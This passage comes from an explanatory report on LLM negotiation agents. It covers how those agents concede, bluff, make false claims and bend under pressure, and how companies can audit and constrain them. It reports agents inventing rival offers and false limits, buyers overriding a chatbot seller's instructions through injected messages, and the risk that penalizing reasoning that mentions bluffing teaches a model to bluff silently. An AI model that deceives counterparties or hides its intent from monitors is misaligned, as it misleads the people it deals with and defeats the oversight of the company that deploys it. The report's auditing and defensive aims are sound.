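When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better. The seller's result fell by 0.044, which could be chance, but there is no sign that having the list helped the seller.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers scored each change in an agent's offer in two ways. The concession score adds up the moves toward what the other side wanted, according to the agent's reasoning. The own-gain score averages the moves on the agent's own top priorities, counting moves in its favor as positive. Both scores measure each move as a fraction of the agent's permitted range.

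Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a large down payment, and notes that the buyer wants a lower price. The seller cuts the price by $3,000, a tenth of the $30,000 price range, so its concession score is 0.1. If it asks for nothing in return, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If it also raises the down payment from 20% to 27.5%, which is 0.3 of the down payment range, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1.

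Agents' own gain was typically near zero or negative on turns when they made concessions. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers generally moved toward what they thought buyers wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought sellers wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the model or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

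The own-gain score counts all of an agent's top priorities equally, so a seller that gives up 0.1 on its third priority to win 0.1 on its first scores zero, although it is better off. Some of the concessions may therefore have been more sensible than they look. But the final results support the same conclusion. So do 123 negotiations over a sedan, in which the first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did.

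The sellers' reasoning and offers, read together, suggest that they identified what buyers wanted but failed to charge for it. An analyst who read only the reasoning would expect them to bargain well, while one who saw only the offers might think they were being kind or didn't know what the concessions were worth.

### False claims and broken promises

Free text lets agents explain themselves, but it also lets them mislead. In the free-text house negotiations of *LLM Rationalis?*, o4-mini invented an alternative deal 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. With only 100 negotiations per model, the gap between 7% and 3% could be chance. In separate tests that varied each side's bargaining power, invented alternatives were more common when the prompt left out the details of the house and its neighbors.

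An agent that can send only prices cannot invent a rival buyer, but it can still bluff. For example, a buyer who could pay $100 for a desk but rejects that price to try to get it for $90 misleads the seller about how much they can pay.

Auditors who know an agent's instructions can check its claims against those instructions. In the cologne sale, both the buyer and the seller misstated their limits. The seller wrote that it could not go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. Neither `[REJECT]` nor `[BUY] $30` contains a false statement, so an audit of the actions alone would have missed both bluffs. It would also have missed that the untrained buyer told the seller its true limit, which it ended up paying.

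An outsider who cannot see an agent's instructions can compare its messages with its later moves, for instance by counting how often it raises a bid that it called final. Diplomacy allows a stricter test because players promise specific moves. But a broken promise does not prove a lie, since a player's plans can change after the message, as Cicero's could. A buyer who calls $95 final and later pays $100 may have been bluffing, or may have learned in between that the lamp was included. An auditor can tell which only by knowing what the agent planned when it wrote the message.

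### Why private reasoning is imperfect evidence too

An agent's private reasoning is sometimes useful evidence of what it planned. The trained cologne buyer wrote down its $56 budget just before claiming that it could pay no more than $30, so it had not forgotten the budget. It also described the bid in its reasoning as a way to pressure the seller. A deliberate bluff is therefore likely, though the buyer never mentioned a plan to lie about its limit, and "I can go no higher" is also a stock phrase in haggling.

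Other parts of the same transcripts are less reliable. The untrained buyer wrote that $60 was within its budget of $56, then told the seller that $60 was too high and bid $56. The written reasoning got the comparison wrong, so it cannot fully explain why the bid stayed within budget. The trained buyer correctly wrote that $30 was well above the seller's cost, but it had never seen that cost and had no basis for being so sure.

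Training can further weaken the link between reasoning and action. Liu and colleagues rewarded whole replies for cheap purchases, so their training could also reinforce private reasoning that had not caused the purchase. If a developer penalizes reasoning that mentions bluffing, the model may learn to keep bluffing without mentioning it.

A company can read its own agent's reasoning but rarely the other side's. Some model providers return only a summary of it, and summarizing is another step at which details can be lost or changed.

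A developer can test whether a note in an agent's reasoning affects its action by editing the note. Suppose the buyer's agent notes that the seller has to move by Friday and then bids $85. The developer runs that turn 50 times with the original note and 50 times with a note that the seller is in no hurry. If the average bid rises from $85 to $92, the note affects the bid. If the average stays the same, the note may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have taken the deadline from the conversation. Even a clear effect does not show that the note mentions everything that influenced the bid.

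### Auditing mismatches

Since each record can be wrong about the agent's aims, an audit should look for places where they disagree and then test possible explanations. A company can do this for its own agent in seven steps:

1. **Save everything separately.** For each turn, log the private reasoning, the message, the action, the open offer and the model version. Keep the agent's instructions too, including its limit and any real alternatives or deadlines.
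2. **Compare the message with the action.** Software can flag a price that appears only in the message, or a message that agrees to a deal while the action rejects it. A person or a second model should look for conditions that the action leaves out.
3. **Check factual claims against the instructions.** Mark each claim about a limit, deadline or rival offer as true, false or impossible to check. If the instructions never mention a rival buyer, the agent invented one, unless it learned of the buyer during the talks.
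4. **Compare promises with later moves.** List every "final" offer and every promised action, and record what the agent did next and what it had learned in the meantime.
5. **Compare the reasoning with the action.** Look for offers beyond the limit in the notes, plans that the agent dropped, and knowledge about the other side that it never used.
6. **Have two people explain a sample of the mismatches independently.** They should not know how the negotiation ended, because a bluff looks more deliberate once it has succeeded. Report how often they agree.
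7. **Rerun the unclear turns.** Change one thing at a time, such as a line of reasoning or a rule in the prompt, and repeat each version often enough to separate an effect from random variation.

The most useful rerun depends on the mismatch.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations | What to change or check |
|---|---|---|
| The message asks for $60, but the action is `[REJECT]` | The agent misunderstands the format, or wants to suggest a price without committing to it | Add a reminder that the other side can accept only a formal offer |
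| The message gives a false limit | The agent is bluffing, or has misread its instructions | Ask the agent privately for its limit before it writes the message |
| The reasoning contains a plan that the action does not follow | The agent learned something new, or the plan never guided it | Edit the plan and see whether the action changes |
| The agent improves a "final" offer | The first claim was a bluff, or the deal has changed | Repeat the turn without the latest news from the other side |

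None of these findings changes a completed sale. If the agent formally accepted $100, the company owes $100, even if its reasoning shows the agent misread the price. The company can use the audit to correct the agent before the next negotiation.

The audit report should give the number of false claims both per negotiation and per checkable claim. Otherwise, an agent that rarely writes anything will look more honest than one that writes often. The report should also give the sample size, because finding no false claims in a small sample proves little. If an agent makes a false claim in 3% of its negotiations, an audit of 100 will find none about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, auditors need about 300 negotiations without a false claim.

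## Protecting a deployed agent from pressure and from accidental promises

An audit can improve an agent's later negotiations, but the company is still bound by deals the agent has already made, so the designer of an agent that trades with real money also has to limit how much one bad negotiation can cost. With free text, the other side's messages can push the agent into a bad deal, and the agent can promise something the company never meant to give. Restricting what the agent writes doesn't protect it from what it reads, so the designer has to make separate decisions about incoming and outgoing text.

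### Begging and insults

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that emotional messages work on language models. They had GPT-4 play three bargaining games against a copy of itself, with 80 games per pairing. In some games, they prompted one side to fake desperation and beg, which raised its payoffs by 20%. In others, they prompted it to be sly and insult its opponent.

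Insults were riskier. In one game, the first player had $100 to share, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree. A second player with no special instructions almost never got more than half. One that used insults got more than half in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more games ended without a deal.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the prompts probably changed the offers as well as the tone. One insulting buyer opened with an offer of 10 for an object it valued at 60, and an agent limited to prices could have made the same offer.

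Liu and colleagues ran a newer version of this test on the buyer they had trained and on GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning. They added a short paragraph to the seller's prompt with instructions to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The buyer's reward is its share of the possible gain, or zero if there is no deal.

| Seller | GPT-5.4's reward | GPT-5.4's agreement rate | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's agreement rate |
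|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.766 | 92.0% |
| Begging | 0.380 | 89.3% | 0.695 | 76.6% |
| Insulting | 0.126 or 0.227 | 63.7% | 0.499 | 73.2% |
| Unyielding | −0.001 or 0.026 | 6.6% | 0.117 | 40.0% |

Two cells have two values because the paper's main text and appendix give different values. The agreement rates come from the appendix, so they belong with the second value.

GPT-5.4's share was only 0.022 smaller with the begging seller than with the neutral one. That drop is less than its standard error of about 0.027, so it could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues blame "artificial empathy" for the small share that general-purpose models took from the begging seller, but GPT-5.4 took about as small a share from the neutral one. Some weaker models lost more. With reasoning turned off, the share taken by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.286 to 0.171.

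The insulting seller did more damage, mostly because more negotiations failed. GPT-5.4 kept 43.8% of the gain in its deals with the neutral seller. If it had kept the same share in the 63.7% of negotiations with the insulting seller that ended in a deal, its reward would have been about 0.28. Failed negotiations therefore explain roughly 70% of the fall from 0.402 to 0.227. Some of those failures may have had little to do with the insults, since a seller told to be aggressive may also refuse more offers. The unyielding seller was instructed to refuse, and hiding its messages from the buyer would not have made it more willing to sell.

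Pressure also led some models to bid over their budgets. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, did so in 15.6% of negotiations with the neutral seller, 36.9% with the insulting one and 52.0% with the unyielding one. GPT-5.4 never did. Software that rejects any bid over the budget would have stopped them all, whatever the seller wrote.

### Instructions inside a message

A language model receives its owner's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An opponent can exploit this by writing a message that looks like a new instruction, as one entry in the 2025 negotiation competition did to learn what its opponents would accept.

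Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023), in *Negotiating with LLMs*, watched members of the public try to buy a used car from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The agent asked for $45,000, and its prompt gave a price range of $10,000 to $50,000 for similar cars. About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal. Some buyers got the agent to accept prices that made no sense, either by overriding its instructions or by giving it misleading context it did not question.

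That agent was unusually exposed because its instructions arrived through the same chat box as the buyers' messages and set no minimum price. Newer models resist such tricks better, but a company can't count on a model to resist every one.

An honest mistake can have a similar effect. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' games, GPT-4 held all the money and offered an even split. GPT-3.5 replied with a proposal that required it to pay money it did not have. GPT-4 pointed out the error but raised its offer to $60, then to $70 after another impossible proposal. With a fixed action for proposing a split, the software could have returned the impossible proposals to GPT-3.5 before GPT-4 saw them.

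If the other side can send only messages like `offer(price=95)`, it cannot send an instruction, a plea or an insult. But any remaining text field can still carry one. For example, someone selling a desk can put an instruction in its description or in a box for other terms.

A company often cannot control how the other side writes, but it can have one model read the messages and fill in a short form, and a second model negotiate from the form alone. A hostile message might still cause the first model to report a false price. But if that model isn't given the company's limit and cannot accept offers, it can't reveal the limit or close a bad deal. The negotiating model never sees the message, so it also misses any detail the form has no field for, such as a scratch on the top of a desk.

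FishBargain, the selling agent on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu, uses one part of this design, a component that extracts the buyer's current offer from the chat. But as Kong and colleagues describe it, the model that chooses the next action also reads the whole chat, so manipulative messages still reach it.

### Bad deals without any pressure

An agent can agree to a loss-making deal even when nobody is pressuring it. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, where agents could write messages, the weakest tier of models accepted a loss in 19.2% of completed deals, and the other tiers almost never did, even though every agent's prompt prohibited losses.

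GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B made about 127 of the 138 loss-making deals, with rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. Neither model reasons before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason, had a rate of 2.9%. The two worst models are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of age.

Buyers made 109 of the 138 mistakes. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by its cost of $30 per unit, while a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. One buyer proposed paying $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin". Selling all 40 units at the retail price of $60 would have brought in $2,400, and its expected revenue was only $2,160.63 because demand might fall short of 40. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

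Removing the messages would not correct this arithmetic. It might still prevent some bad deals, such as those an agent accepts because the other side assures it that the price is fair. Liang and Xu don't report how often agents made loss-making deals without messages, so we can't tell from their results whether it would. People do make such deals without words, as some did in the numbers-only house negotiations.

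### Checking the profit before every binding action

Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check, which is a simple piece of software between the agent and the market. For the desk buyer, it compares the price with $120. For their supply contracts, the check has two parts:

- The seller's payment must be at least the quantity times the unit cost.
- The buyer's payment must be no more than the retail price times the number of units it expects to sell.

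The software has to run the check before the agent sends an offer as well as before it accepts one, because both bad contracts described above began as the losing side's own proposal, which the other side could accept at once.

When the software blocks an action, it should show the reason only to its own agent. If the other side also sees "over budget", it can find the buyer's limit by raising its price step by step until the message appears. After two or three blocked attempts, the software can end the talks or pass them to a person.

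The check uses only numbers from the company's own records and the formal offer, so no message can influence it. It works equally well against a miscalculation, an insult or an inserted instruction. It also catches some clerical errors, such as a unit price entered as the total payment.

The check still allows any deal that is profitable on paper, including a desk for $119. The untrained cologne buyer that paid its whole $56 budget would have passed it. FishBargain also has price bounds, yet in tests it kept only about 15% of the gap between the seller's minimum and the asking price.

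A deal with an expected profit can also lose money. If the supply buyer pays $2,100 for its 40 units, the deal passes the check with an expected profit of about $61. But the buyer needs to sell 35 units to break even, and with average demand of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, it will sell fewer than that about 31% of the time. A cautious company could require a larger margin.

The check also misses costs that appear only in the messages. Suppose the seller of the desk agrees to $85 and promises free delivery, which costs the seller $10. The price passes the check because it is above the $80 minimum, but the seller keeps only $75.

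Liang and Xu consider the check essential for weak models and think stronger ones need only lighter monitoring. But the check only compares two numbers, which takes almost no computation, and their own results are a reason to use it for all models. When they paired the strongest models from different companies, three of the 1,440 deals lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. That model had made no loss-making deals against a copy of itself. Three in 480 sales is a rough estimate, but at that rate a company that signed 10,000 contracts would lose money on about 60 of them.

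### When the law counts the words

In an experiment, a message binds nobody because the rules say so. In a real sale, the law decides what the message is worth.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in his family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, stated on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the company responsible for everything on its website.

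The tribunal based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on, so it did not need to find that the chatbot had made a contract. A company that labels its agent's messages "not binding" may therefore still owe money to a customer who trusted one of them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a business buyer with its own lawyers may find it harder to show that it reasonably relied on a chat message.

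The law may treat an absurd deal differently from a plausible promise. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. One provision bars a party from relying on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew or should have known this. That could protect a seller whose agent was tricked into selling a $45,000 car for $1. It would do little for a seller whose agent promised free delivery, because sellers often offer that.

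Agents make false statements often enough to matter. Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning. According to its labels, in 9.4% of 13,023 turns an agent claimed a constraint that did not exist, which is more than one such claim for every two negotiations. Nobody checked these labels against human judgments, so the figure is only a rough guide. Many of the claims may be ordinary haggling about what a side can afford, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. But an agent that invents constraints may also invent facts about the goods, and a buyer is more likely to rely on those.

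### How real and trial systems handle text

FishBargain gives its agent a lot of freedom in what it writes, even though the agent is partly meant to answer buyers when the seller is away. Its language tactics are chosen at random from a set of seven, and two of them can create obligations: offering extra value, such as a gift or free shipping, and promising good after-sales service. If each tactic is equally likely, an agent that writes five messages has about an 81% chance of being told to use at least one of these two (1 − (5/7)⁵). A third tactic is to warn that the item may sell out soon. Kong and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the seller has a gift to give or whether anyone else wants the item.

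Company purchasing systems tend to have more controls than agents working for individuals. A person selling a used bicycle on Xianyu, for example, is unlikely to have written any rules for the agent. Liang and Xu write that systems such as Pactum's, which Walmart uses, give the agent the contract terms, a permitted range for each and rules to fall back on, and that companies usually add cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off. These controls suit small supply contracts, where the company knows in advance which terms it wants to discuss.

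Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the trial in which employees' agents traded on their own, went furthest in removing people from the negotiation. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. A profit check cannot correct the weaker agents' disadvantage, because their owners may still get an acceptable deal every time.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested agents in a simulated market that combines free messages with structured orders and payments. Customers' agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, so a business gained far more from replying quickly than from making a better offer. The structured orders recorded these purchases accurately but did not make the agents compare offers.

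### Keeping some of the words

A company that removes all text to avoid these dangers will lose some sales. On eBay's German site, messages prevented about one in seven failures among the bargainers who used them. In Liang and Xu's experiment, messages raised the agreement rate by 2.5 percentage points overall, but not for the strongest models.

The company can compare that gain with the cost of careless promises. Suppose it enters 1,000 negotiations, each completed purchase is worth $20 to it, and messages raise the agreement rate by 2.5 percentage points. That adds 25 purchases, worth $500. If an unintended promise costs $50 to honor, ten of them cancel the gain, so messages are worthwhile only if the agent makes such promises in fewer than 1% of negotiations. In large contracts with many terms, both the added agreements and the mistakes involve more money.

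Few companies have to choose between unlimited text and none. The designs below fall in between, and a company can combine them.

| Design | Protection | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Messages are visible but never binding, and both sides confirm a full list of terms | The final record shows which promises count | An extra step before each sale |
| The agent chooses from sentences that a person has approved | The agent cannot invent a promise or a fact | Answers to unexpected questions |
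| A separate model turns incoming messages into a form | Pleas, insults and instructions don't reach the negotiating model | Reasons and details that the form omits |
| A person handles anything outside the form | Someone with authority decides on unusual terms | Speed, and the cost of that person's time |

In the first design, suppose the desk seller's agent makes a formal offer of $95 and writes, "I'll throw in the lamp." Before sending the message, the software checks it for terms missing from the offer, then prompts the agent to either add the lamp to the offer or delete the sentence. If the agent adds the lamp, both sides see the same summary before the buyer accepts: one desk, one lamp, $95, collection by the buyer, and no other promises. The seller's profit check then runs on the whole package, including a value for the lamp.

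This does not stop a begging or insulting message from influencing the agent, and the software may fail to recognize an unusual promise. The summary gives the buyer a chance to notice what is missing and should make it harder to claim later that an earlier message was part of the deal. But a buyer who believes a lie about the desk's condition may still accept an accurate list of terms.

Approved sentences suit routine exchanges. An agent buying a desk can reject a price with "That's more than I can pay" or "I've seen similar desks for less", and a person can decide in advance when each is true enough to use. But an agent selling a desk may have no approved sentence to answer a buyer who asks whether it will fit through a narrow door. The agent can pass the question to its owner, who can measure the desk while a $95 offer stays open.
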